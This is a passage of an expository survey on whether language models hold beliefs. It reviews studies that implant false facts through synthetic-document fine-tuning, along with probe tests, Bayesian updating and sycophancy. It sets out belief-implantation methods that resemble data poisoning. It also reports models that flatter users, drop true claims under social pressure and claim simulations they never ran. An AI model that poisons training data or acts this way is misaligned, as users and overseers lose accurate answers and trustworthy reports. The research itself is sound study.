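Hase and colleagues also list twelve problems with editing as a way to change beliefs. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes without a source or evidence, so even a perfect reasoner wouldn't know how much else to revise. Learning that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots doesn't settle whether both are American or both Canadian. If the moon turned out to be made of cheese, we would hardly know what to think about the rocks that the Apollo astronauts brought back. Some failures on ripple tests may therefore come from unanswerable questions. A deeper problem is that a model may have no learned process for revising beliefs, and even if it has one, a small amount of training on questions and answers might not trigger it. The ROME formula bypasses any such process by changing the weights directly.

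### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran much broader tests. They measured what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one that the model learned in its original training. They used 24 facts of four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant falsehood | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
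| Subtle falsehood | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. This avoids some of the puzzles that Hase and colleagues raise. If gravity follows a different law, for example, the description can include whether a year is still the same length. They then tried three ways of implanting each fact in Llama 3.3 70B.

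For prompting, they had a Claude model write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible, and kept the most effective one. For editing, they used AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME that makes many edits at once. AlphaEdit has a stricter safeguard for other facts. It allows only a change $\Delta$ for which

$$\Delta K_0 = 0$$

where the columns of $K_0$ are keys from 20,000 passages of Wikipedia, so the layer's output for those passages should stay the same. In the toy example no useful change would satisfy this, because the old keys used both numbers. A real layer has thousands of numbers, and ordinary text leaves many combinations of them almost unused.

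AlphaEdit requires each fact to have a subject and an object, so the researchers had to break each description into single sentences. Short sentences lost their connection to the rest of the story. In longer ones, the key, which should represent only the subject, came to represent the whole sentence. Adding more rewordings of each fact didn't help. AlphaEdit's poor results are therefore partly due to the complexity of the facts. A simple fact such as "the Tarnwick bridge is closed" would suit it better than the story of a Kansas referendum.

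The remaining method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which Sutradhar and Roger later built on. A language model first listed kinds of document, such as news articles and textbook chapters, then generated ideas for each kind, and then wrote and revised the full texts. The researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents for each fact, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They put a tag at the top of every generated document so that Llama would learn the fact without mentioning it in every conversation. The documents for one fact cost about $80 to generate.

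### Putting the fact to use

Someone who believed that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F would use that figure in other tasks as well as repeat it. Slocum and colleagues therefore asked their models to write code for a smart oven, advise on temperature safety in a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's yearly maintenance costs, which depend on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Another language model classified each answer as fitting the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

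Models that had learned the facts from documents usually passed all three kinds of test, though less often for blatant falsehoods. So did models that had the facts in their prompt. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed. One of the subtle falsehoods was that Dr Elena Marconi, an invented researcher, discovered in 2018 that traders unconsciously favour prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should require courses in psychology, the document-trained model recommended them and cited Marconi's research. The prompted model gave almost the same answer. The AlphaEdit model gave arguments on both sides and didn't mention her.

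Training on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description worked as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for indirect ones. A model trained only on rewordings of the council's notice about the Tarnwick bridge, for example, might say that the bridge was closed and still route an ambulance across it. It would be more likely to avoid the bridge if its training had also included bus timetables, minutes of meetings and complaints from shopkeepers that reflected the closure.

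The document-trained models also answered in line with the false facts in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although every document was in English. This would be hard to explain if training had only stored strings of text.

The results for events after the knowledge cutoff need more caution. The original model already favoured many of the false versions, because the real events had been surprising. It declined to answer about half of the direct questions on these events, and the document-trained model declined about a fifth. The scores count only the questions a model answered.

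### Holding on to the fact under challenge

On the tests of use, prompting looked about as good as document training, but the results differed when the researchers put the models under pressure. In one test, they told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. The document-trained model still answered that Kansas voters had passed the 2022 amendment by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both correctly answered that it had failed.

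The researchers also had another language model argue against each false fact over four turns. The document-trained Kansas model maintained its account and explained it with details from the false description, such as high turnout in rural counties, while the prompted model ended by apologising for an account that didn't make sense. Training on documents also did better than prompting in Sutradhar and Roger's push-back test.

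Longer reasoning made little difference. With six of the implanted facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, Slocum and colleagues asked for more steps, more rigour or more time, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The model rarely switched its answer partway through. In one case its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes, but it still settled on 450°F. This is limited evidence of belief, because the reasoning may not have tested the implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training in reasoning doesn't reward models for questioning what they already hold.

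The document-trained models might only have been playing along. To check this, the researchers told the original model to pretend that a false fact was true. It answered ordinary questions as if it were true, but did so much less when told to examine its own reasoning. The researchers also set up situations in which acting on the false fact would do real harm. In these, the document-trained model followed the false fact much more often than the pretending model did, for the subtle falsehoods and the pre-cutoff events. This is a good test because someone who was only pretending that a bridge was open wouldn't send an ambulance over it. It doesn't completely rule out pretence, though. Smith and colleagues point out that implanted beliefs can still involve role-play or vary with context, as a model's other beliefs can, and that this probably depends more on what the belief is about than on how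 it got there.

**Gravity.** Blatant falsehoods were the weak point. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on documents in which Newton discovered that gravity follows an inverse-cube law:

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^3}$$

Doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force to a quarter under the true law, which has $r^2$, but to an eighth under the false one. The model used the false law when it solved physics problems. But when the researchers gave it a passage that stated the false law and asked what was wrong, it correctly identified the law as the error.

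A student might do the same with a formula from a bad textbook, using it in every exercise but spotting the mistake as soon as a teacher asked her to check. We would probably say that she had never really thought about it, or that she half believed it. The model used the false law in its calculations, which a stored sentence wouldn't explain, but it also kept the true law and used it when the question called for criticism, so neither "belief" nor "storage" describes it well. The model also had plenty of other knowledge that conflicted with the false law, such as the fact that planets could not keep stable orbits under an inverse-cube law.

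**Plausibility.** The researchers could roughly predict which facts would take hold from the probability the original model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question. That probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most of their tests. Asking the model to rate each fact's plausibility worked less well. Using more distinct documents helped most with blatant falsehoods. For one of these, about a supposed habit among programmers, the model's agreement in direct questions fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents many times instead of using 40,000 different ones.

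**Contrary evidence.** Argument rarely moved the document-trained models, but a search result did. Slocum and colleagues placed a model in a simulated search session that returned a full description of the true facts, and its agreement with the false fact fell sharply. When the search returned the false description instead, the original model moved about as far towards the falsehood. The models followed an authoritative page whether it was true or false, so the first result does not show that they weigh evidence well. A planner trained on the Tarnwick closure would probably accept a council page announcing that the bridge had reopened. But its weights would not change, so in the next conversation it would again treat the bridge as closed.

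### Telling implanted facts from real ones

Truth probes, which classify statements by the network's activity, gave mixed results. Slocum and colleagues fitted an ordinary probe on general knowledge and applied it to the true and false versions of each implanted fact. They counted a success when the probe scored the false version as true and the true version as false. Document training succeeded for most facts other than the blatant falsehoods. But so did prompting, and the prompted models dropped the same facts when someone told them to think again. A model can therefore score high on this probe with only a very shallow commitment to the fact.

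They also ran a harder test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones with generated documents. The test also included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained an adversarial probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. If any single direction in the network's activity still marked the implanted falsehoods as false, this probe had a good chance of finding it. Because the implanted true facts came from the same kind of document, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising generated text.

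The adversarial probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the post-cutoff facts and three of the five pre-cutoff events. For those facts, at least, the researchers found no linear difference between the implanted claims and true ones. When they removed the implanted true facts from the probe's training data, the probe could also use signs of generated text. It then detected more of the pre-cutoff events but still missed all the post-cutoff facts.

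A probe can detect an implanted claim even if the model doesn't disbelieve it. Slocum and colleagues broke the probe's direction down into simpler components and found that it relied partly on whether a statement resembled a hypothetical, such as what would happen to a baseball at 90% of the speed of light, and partly on whether the statement seemed normal or surprising. The generated documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been detecting their style. An engineer could remove that cue by writing documents with fewer such words. The resemblance to hypotheticals is more interesting, because a model that treated a claim as hypothetical might well reason from it without accepting it.

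Models trained on the same documents often named the implanted fact when the researchers asked whether they held any surprising beliefs. Without the tag and the ordinary web pages, training also made models bring up the fact where it was irrelevant. One such model had learned a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and mentioned the drug when a user wanted general advice on a career in health policy. Models named the implanted fact at about the same rate whether the researchers asked what false information or what true information they had recently learned. The fact was more prominent than most knowledge, which usually comes up only when it's relevant.

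### Neighbouring claims and invented companies

Believing something should change a person's confidence in related claims but not in unrelated ones. In exploratory tests on two small Llama 3 models, the results depended on the model and the fact. After the model with three billion weights was trained on false baking advice, its truth-probe score for the advice rose from 0.27 to 0.80, and its average score for claims that the advice made more likely rose from 0.48 to 0.75. In the model with eight billion weights, the score for the advice rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the scores for related claims hardly changed. When the larger model was trained on the blatant falsehood that arithmetic varies from place to place, however, its score for related claims rose from 0.44 to 0.60.

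Surprisingly, related claims with probe scores near 0 or 1 before training shifted more in these tests than claims near 0.5. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found implausible facts the hardest to implant. Both findings may hold, because a claim that starts near 0 has more room to rise, and a higher probe score doesn't mean that the claim would survive criticism. Each group contained only 20 claims, and a probe's score is not a degree of belief, so the numbers are at best a rough guide to resistance.

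Generated documents are full of invented people, institutes and drugs, and a model that learns to treat those as real may become less careful about others. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call this reality drift. They gave models sentences to complete, such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional". Let $b(e)$ be the resulting score for a thing $e$, from 0 to 1. The separation between real things and made-up things is

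$$\text{Sep} = \overline{b}_{\text{real}} - \overline{b}_{\text{made-up}}$$

where each bar stands for an average, and reality drift is the amount by which training reduces it. None of the things in the comparison appeared in the training documents.

They implanted five false claims in Qwen3-14B by training the finished chat model on documents in the usual way. The model's agreement with the claims rose from 9.8% to 92.8%, but the separation fell from 87.3 to 67.4 points. The drift was much worse in models trained on documents describing a habit of behaviour, such as a concern for animal welfare. On average, these models gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%, and Harry Potter a 55% chance, up from 1%.

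These figures weaken the evidence that such a model has acquired a particular belief. If it has become more likely to call anything with a name real, that may partly explain why it agrees with an implanted claim. It can't explain all of the agreement, since the models trained on habits still gave much higher scores, around 95%, to the companies and people in their documents. But any test of belief depth should include the comparison with unrelated inventions, because a person who learns of a new company from the newspaper doesn't normally become unsure whether Harry Potter existed.

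Drift seems to come more from the order of training than from learning facts from documents. Nutter and colleagues trained the network as it was before chat training on the false claims, then added the resulting change in weights to the finished chat model, which they call grafting. Agreement with the false claims reached 81.8%, somewhat less than before, and the separation fell only to 80.5 points. In another experiment, they trained on documents about animal welfare first and then did the chat training themselves, and the drift almost vanished. Tagging each document also removed most of the drift in the models trained on habits. Slocum and colleagues used such a tag, so their models probably drifted less.

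### A person raised on false books

One of the blatant falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues implanted was that New Zealand has a third main island, Middle Island, with a capital called Meridian. A woman who grew up in a remote house where every atlas, novel and encyclopedia included that island might count its people when she estimates New Zealand's population, plan a ferry trip to it, and insist to a doubtful visitor that it exists. She would clearly believe in Middle Island, even though her belief is false, came entirely from text, and took hold because many books agreed.

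These results make a strong case that the document-trained models acquired beliefs, at least where the facts were plausible. The models applied the fact to new tasks, drew conclusions from it, and kept it when someone objected. Nearly every account of belief requires such behavior, and the AlphaEdit models lacked it. A notebook does none of these things, however many times its owner copies the sentence into it. Slocum and colleagues conclude that document training often, but not always, implants genuine beliefs.

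The first argument against belief is that the models learned plausible falsehoods even from documents labelled as deceptive. If every book in the house had carried a notice on its first page saying that it was written to deceive her, the woman would presumably have doubted what the books said about Middle Island. Slocum and colleagues put a similar notice at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. In another version, they also listed the false parts. The warnings reduced the models' uptake of blatant falsehoods but made almost no difference to more plausible ones. When shown the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, a model easily recognised that they were not, but this ability had little effect on what it learned from them.

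The standing of the supposed experts hardly mattered either. When the researchers replaced the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, believable invented ones, or none at all, the models took up the facts to about the same degree. Documents that contradicted one another or stated the fact only vaguely were much less effective. These results suggest that what the models took up depended on what the documents repeated, and hardly at all on whether anyone had reason to believe them. The facts did not take hold, however, when the researchers trained on conversations that instructed the model to pretend the facts were true, because the belief disappeared once they removed the instruction. The model had apparently learned to play a part, whereas a warning that a text was false did not lead it to do so.

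A defender can reply that a bad origin doesn't prevent a state from being a belief. People pick up opinions from advertisements and forget where they came from. Even a state caused by a blow to the head would be a belief if it guided what the person did and he could give it up for good reasons. On this view, the warnings show that document training is a careless way of forming beliefs, and the important question is whether the model can revise them afterwards. The search experiment is better evidence on that question than the debates. It showed that the model responded to pages, but not yet that it judged evidence soundly.

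The woman in the remote house can also take a boat to New Zealand and find open water where she expected Middle Island, while a model that only reads needs a written correction. This difference affects how well each can correct a false belief. It is less clear that it affects whether they have one before then, since the woman believed in the island for years before she thought of checking.

Neither her word "Meridian" nor the model's refers to any city. The tests of belief depth can give the same results for an invented place as for a real one, because they compare a model's answers and activity with a description the researchers wrote. Suppose developers train one copy of a model on documents by people who have stood at the barrier on the Tarnwick bridge, and another on equally varied documents about a bridge that never existed. Both copies might plan detours, withstand an argument and pass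 the adversarial probe, but only the first would have learned its bridge's name from people talking about a real bridge.

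## Tests of whether answers hang together and respond to evidence

Researchers have tested whether a model's answers fit together as a person's might, and whether they change when the evidence does. For example, a dispatcher who thinks the Tarnwick bridge is probably closed might put the chance of closure at 80%, turn down an even bet that the bridge is open, and send the ambulance by Mill Lane. If she said 80% and then took the bet, her colleagues would wonder what she really thought.

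### Sixteen questions and one number

Smolin and Wilder treat a belief as a hidden number that each answer reflects imperfectly. They collected 500 cases in each of three fields. In the medical cases, a model reads a patient's age, body mass index and history, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second field, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify who is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown is whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about two versions of a social science survey experiment, and the unknown is whether the first produced the higher average result.

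The model answered 16 prompts about every case. In three, it estimated how likely the unknown was, once as a number and twice by choosing among five options. In the other 13, it made a decision. One of these prompts was just the question of whether to screen the patient. Four set a threshold, such as screening anyone with at least a 20% chance of disease. Four offered a bet, such as gaining 4 points if the patient has the disease and losing 1 if not. Four specified how bad each mistake was, such as counting a missed case as four times as bad as a needless test. These three examples call for the same decision because each puts the cutoff for saying yes at a 20% chance of disease.

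For a yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder assume that

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a=1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here $a=1$ means that the model answers yes, and $z$ is its hidden degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the patient has the disease. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, which is 0 at 50% and negative below that. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how readily the model answers yes to this kind of prompt, and $\beta$, which must be positive, measures how sharply its answer depends on $z$. Each prompt has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but each patient has a single $z$ across all prompts. The model's numerical estimates must equal $z$ on average, which fixes the scale.

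Suppose that for the 20% threshold, $\alpha$ is 4.16 and $\beta$ is 3. The model then recommends screening half the time when $z$ is 0.2, as the prompt requires. If its other answers about a patient suggest that $z$ is 0.3, the logit of $z$ is $-0.85$, the right-hand side is 1.62, and the chance that it recommends screening is 0.83. For a patient with $z$ at 0.1, the chance is 0.08. A weaker model might have an $\alpha$ of 0.416 and a $\beta$ of 0.3. It would also recommend screening half the time when $z$ is 0.2, but the chances for these two patients would be 0.54 and 0.44, so its belief about a patient would hardly affect its recommendation.

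Smolin and Wilder fitted these quantities on some cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they estimated $z$ from the three likelihood answers alone and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves did not noticeably improve the predictions.

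A formula fitted to enough examples can reproduce many patterns, so predicting answers to prompts it wasn't fitted to is a stronger test. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two ways of framing a decision and predicted answers under a third, then did the same with three fields. Predictions for the best models stayed accurate. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to say yes when the same choice was framed as a bet, an effect largely absent in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, but don't hold them directly as probabilities. That is plausible for a model whose answers at least move in the right direction, since a person can be fairly sure it will rain and still be bad at working out odds.

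For the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for what such a request misses. They asked for a probability in one conversation and a diagnosis in another, then checked whether the diagnosis contained information about the patient's true condition that the stated probability lacked. It did for every model and task, so the stated probabilities left out slightly more information that the models had. Taking the diagnosis into account reduced the error in predicting the true condition by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues point out that passing their tests would not prove that a model holds the belief it reports, only that the tests had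 failed to disprove it, and that a sufficiently skilled deceiver could pass.

### Opinions that form during reasoning

A model may not have a settled view of a case until it has reasoned about it. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per field, without asking them for a number. They then sampled five independent probability estimates from the end of each line. Typically, about half the variation in a model's estimates for one case depended on which line of reasoning preceded the estimate. The evidence was the same each time, and the lines differed only because the software picks tokens at random.

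For example, a model reasoning about the Tarnwick bridge might focus on the guidebook and give an estimate near 40%, or focus on a missing bus and give one near 80%. Smolin and Wilder could usually predict a decision better from estimates that followed the same line of reasoning than from estimates that followed a different one. The reasoning therefore seems to shape an opinion that later answers draw on, much as a person makes up her mind by thinking something through. An ambulance service, however, would want an opinion that depended less on which line of reasoning the model happened to follow.

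### What Bayes' rule requires

Coherent answers at one moment don't show how a model responds to news. Bayes' rule gives the standard for that. Suppose a system puts the probability that the bridge is closed, $C$, at 0.1. It then learns that there is a queue, $Q$, at the Mill Lane crossing. A queue has a probability of 0.6 if the bridge is closed and 0.1 if it is open. The new probability should be

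$$P(C \mid Q) = \frac{P(Q \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(Q \mid C)\,P(C) + P(Q \mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C)} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.4$$

A system that jumps to 0.9 has overreacted, and one that stays at 0.1 has ignored the queue.

If there is no queue, the same rule lowers the probability to 0.047. Before checking, the system should expect a queue with probability 0.15, so the average of its two possible later credences is

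$$0.15 \times 0.4 + 0.85 \times 0.047 = 0.10$$

which is its present credence. This holds for anyone who follows Bayes' rule. If you could tell in advance that the evidence would on average make you more confident, you would already have a reason to be more confident. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. It allows large changes of mind but no predictable drift. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the requirement to a model that reads back its own earlier answers, where any steady drift would be a fault because those answers contain no news.

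These rules don't specify where a system should start or how likely a queue really is, so a system could follow them perfectly and still be wrong about the bridge.

### How closely models follow it

In 2024, Wilie and colleagues introduced an early test, Belief-R, of whether models revise a conclusion appropriately when they get new evidence. According to *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026), even large models performed near chance. They sometimes changed their answers too readily and sometimes failed to change them when the evidence warranted it.

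*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) studies small models trained only to predict text. In one example, a speaker says that he prefers reading social observers, and the model then completes a sentence about whether his favourite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The researchers used each model's own probabilities to calculate how far the remark should shift the odds, and compared that with the actual shift. The two matched more closely in larger models, but every model shifted the odds too little. In the largest Qwen 2.5 model they tested, with about 15 billion weights, the logarithm of the odds moved only about half as far as it should have. Given the queue at Mill Lane, such a model would raise its probability from 0.10 to 0.21 instead of 0.40.

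Larger models that can reason before answering do much better, at least at calculating probabilities from evidence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein and told each model the exact probability of each experimental result for each class. The model chose experiments, saw the results, and stated a probability for each class. Without written reasoning, models' final probability for the right class was at least 30 percentage points below an ideal reasoner's. With reasoning, recent models came very close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner. In harder worlds, where no simple formula gives the answer, models sometimes reported the results of simulations they had never run. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could execute code, it wrote a real simulation and again came close to the ideal.

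This is strong evidence that models can work out what evidence supports, but weaker evidence that their own beliefs change accordingly, since the researchers supplied the probabilities and asked for the result. A student can do the same calculation in an exam without changing her opinions. In another test, models identified an animal by asking yes-or-no questions and had to supply their own probabilities. Reasoning also helped in this test, though less, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

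Filbry and colleagues also asked for the probabilities of related future events, such as different ranges for a film's review score. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, over half of each model's sets of answers usually broke a basic law of probability. When they asked within one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's, because a model can rank patients in the right order across many prompts even if its probabilities vary a little, but a small variation is enough to stop probabilities adding up to 1.

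Yamin and colleagues directly tested the rule that a current probability should equal the expected value of the later one. They withheld one fact about a patient and asked models for the probability of disease, the probability of disease given each possible value of the missing fact, and the chance of each value. The average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by those chances, should equal the first probability. Most models deviated from this equality by considerably more than a simple statistical predictor did, and the models whose decisions best fitted their stated probabilities did not always do well on this test.

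Models can also drift while reasoning without any new evidence. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a second model rate how confident the text sounded at each step of the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then fitted

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 \, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the confidence before a step, $\Delta b$ is the change and $\varepsilon$ is the part the line doesn't explain. A reasoner that follows Bayes' rule would have a $\beta_1$ of about 0. If $\beta_1$ is 0.1, a model that starts at 0.8 rises by 0.06 more per step than one that starts at 0.2. The score was positive in 51 of 54 tests of step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for disputed opinions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall.

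He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment. In the forecasting tests, scores further from 0 went with less accurate predictions. This counts against a more charitable explanation of positive scores, that the models' initial estimates were too cautious and they rightly became surer as they went on. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are now old.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found no entrenchment when reasoning models received new experimental results. The first results seemed to overwrite most of the models' initial beliefs, and later updates were more appropriate. Models may therefore hold on to an opinion while reasoning on their own but drop it too quickly once data arrive. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models in a simulated courtroom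 followed Bayes' rule fairly well by default, but still departed from it in predictable ways even when instructed to apply it.

### When the user has an opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. Sokol and colleagues cite research that found it widespread in models trained on human ratings, probably because raters preferred answers that agreed with them. Sycophancy at first seems to be strong evidence against belief, since a model that says whatever its user wants to hear doesn't seem to hold a view of its own.

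But a user's opinion can also be evidence, as it may have been in the probe tests with supposed experts. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of an opinion as evidence from the effect of its being the user's. They gave models cases such as a half-finished negotiation, with some evidence about how it would end. A second version added that a named person expected a certain outcome, and a third replaced the name with "I". Any further shift in the model's answer in the third version came from the opinion being the user's.

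Every model that Atwell and colleagues tested this way shifted further towards the user than towards a named third person. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the average extra shift was equivalent to going from 50% to 52%. For a Llama model with three billion weights, it was equivalent to going from 50% to 65%. Nothing in the prompts suggested that the user knew more than the third person, which might have justified the difference. Atwell and colleagues also trained the smallest Llama model to give answers more consistent with Bayes' rule. This removed most of the extra shift towards the user, but the model then shifted much more towards the third person than it had before.

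Sycophancy doesn't by itself show that a model has no belief. A model might say that the Tarnwick bridge is closed, then agree that it is open when a user insists. If the model still routes her ambulance around the bridge by Mill Lane, it was probably only agreeing in words. If it sends the ambulance across the bridge, it may have changed its mind for a bad reason, as people also do. Whether it had a belief to change depends on how consistently it treated the bridge as closed before the user objected.

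### Five settled claims under pressure

Sokol and colleagues looked for core beliefs, which support so much of what a person thinks that she keeps them even when she can't answer an argument against them. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was "I have hands". Sokol and colleagues chose five claims that a model might hold in this way: two and two make four, the Earth is round, evolution is true, the Moon landings happened, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. They regard the Madrid claim as the least central.

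Each conversation opened with a false statement, such as "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", which the model rejected. The researchers then applied pressure for up to 20 turns. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that the model only repeats training data it can't check, exploited its earlier concessions, and criticised its way of arguing. They offered no evidence against the true answer. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement, but not if it admitted some uncertainty while still affirming the truth, or if it presented its answer as hypothetical.

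All eight models from October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave way under social pressure alone, typically within three to eight turns. One model agreed that the Earth was flat, then described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp.

Some of the eight successors from February 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were much harder to persuade. They pointed out contradictions in the user's case and would fail the task rather than abandon the claim. But the researchers got every one of them to yield, mostly through sceptical arguments. A model would concede that its confidence only reflected its training data, apply that concession to the claim, and then withdraw the claim. None of the models that yielded took the obvious option of admitting that it couldn't answer the argument while still saying that the Earth is round.

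These results count against the five claims having protected status in those models under that kind of pressure. They don't show that the models believed nothing. Someone can believe that the Tarnwick bridge is closed and drop the belief when a neighbour says otherwise, because very little else depends on it. The results also don't show how often models yield, since the researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as failing if it failed once. The researchers did not compare the five claims with less important ones, so the claims may have had some protection that was too weak to survive. They also tested no people, who might likewise give up a claim in discussion but still act on it, as a philosophy student might if she agreed in a seminar to suspend judgement about whether she has hands.

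The models might have changed their answers under pressure without being convinced. Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they could not rule out that a model was pretending without saying so. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found that naming a reliable or unreliable source, or telling a model whom to trust, changed its internal activity as well as its answer. Conversational pressure might therefore change a model's internal states too, though that would not prove the model had been convinced.

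### How the results fit together

A model can be coherent at any given moment, respond well to evidence, and still give way to pressure. To see how, suppose that each message changes its degree of belief $z$ by two amounts:

$$\text{logit}(z_{\text{after}}) = \text{logit}(z_{\text{before}}) + e + s$$

Here $e$ is the effect of any evidence in the message and $s$ is the effect of social pressure. Bayes' rule determines the correct value of $e$ and requires $s$ to be 0. Filbry and colleagues supplied evidence with hardly any pressure, while Sokol and colleagues applied pressure without giving any evidence about the claim. Smolin and Wilder measured whether a model's answers all reflect the same $z$, which is possible regardless of how the model acquired that $z$.

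If the queue at Mill Lane has raised a system's credence in the closure to 0.4, and a user's angry insistence that the bridge is open then lowers the log-odds by 2, the credence falls to 0.08. The system may now put the chance of closure at 8%, refuse a bet on it at 4 to 1, and send the ambulance across. These answers are consistent with one another, but they result from the user's anger rather than from evidence about the bridge.

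These studies mostly used different models, so they don't establish that any one model has all three traits. Researchers could test this by pressing a model on a claim and then giving it Smolin and Wilder's 16 kinds of prompt about the same claim. If the model's stated answer changed, its bets and decisions would show whether the pressure had changed more than what it said or the model was only going along with the questioner.

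### Human inconsistency and the sceptic's reply

People also fail these tests. They neglect background rates, react too little to evidence, and answer differently when the wording changes. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared models with people from an earlier study. Both performed the task accurately, but their answers differed significantly from those Bayes' rule gave for their own probabilities. Since people have beliefs despite these failures, belief can't require perfect coherence.

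Hofweber and colleagues distinguish between being irrational, which means falling short of a standard that applies to you, and being arational, which means the standard doesn't apply. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational. A model that breaks a rule of coherence could resemble either, so the failure alone doesn't show that it has no beliefs.

People have beliefs despite making errors, so a model need not be perfectly consistent to have them, but it does need some consistency. A driver who misjudges the odds of a road closure still turns round at the barrier, and her mistakes stand out because most of what she does is consistent. The weakest models in Smolin and Wilder's study lacked this consistency, since their decisions were only loosely related to any single estimate of the patient's condition. The best models had it, and their remaining inconsistencies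 are a poor reason to deny that they have beliefs.

A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that successful prediction establishes belief, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. A programmer could write a risk calculator that turns a patient's details into one number and applies a fixed rule to each of the 16 prompts. It would be more consistent than any language model, yet few people would say that it believed the patient was ill. An interpretationist can answer that the calculator's rules are enough to predict it, as ELIZA's script was, and that it couldn't also play Werewolf. The sceptic may think this difference only shows how little we know about how language models work. The calculator also has no way to find out that it was wrong about a patient. Neither did the models in Smolin and Wilder's main experiment, because they answered from a written description and were never told whether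 the patient had the disease.

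## Systems in use that search, remember and check their results

A model that has only a written description of a patient can't find out that it was wrong about her. Many systems in use in 2026 are less limited. Chatbots search the web, assistants keep notes between conversations, and coding agents run the programs they write and read the error messages. Shanahan thinks additions like these bring talk of a system's "beliefs" closer to the ordinary use of the word. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a more exact way to judge how much each addition contributes.

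### Old corrections and new ones

Reynolds asks whether a language model's outputs are answerable to the things they describe. An output is answerable if a mismatch with its subject can affect whether the system produces, keeps or withdraws it. He doesn't dispute that the model's words can refer to things. A laboratory that reports "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" from a calibrated instrument has several ways to discover an error, but a bare model that writes the same sentence because such figures are common in lab reports has none. The sentence means the same in both cases, and the model's version could be true by luck.

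Training text gives a model what Reynolds calls derivative answerability, because the text reflects past corrections. People who wrote about the Tarnwick bridge may have corrected one another for years, as when an editor fixed the date of its construction. A model trained on the later documents benefits from those corrections, although nobody looks at the bridge again. This works only if the writers were correcting their text against the facts. Propagandists also revise their work, but to persuade an audience or satisfy a party, and a model trained on a lot of propaganda would inherit the results of those revisions.

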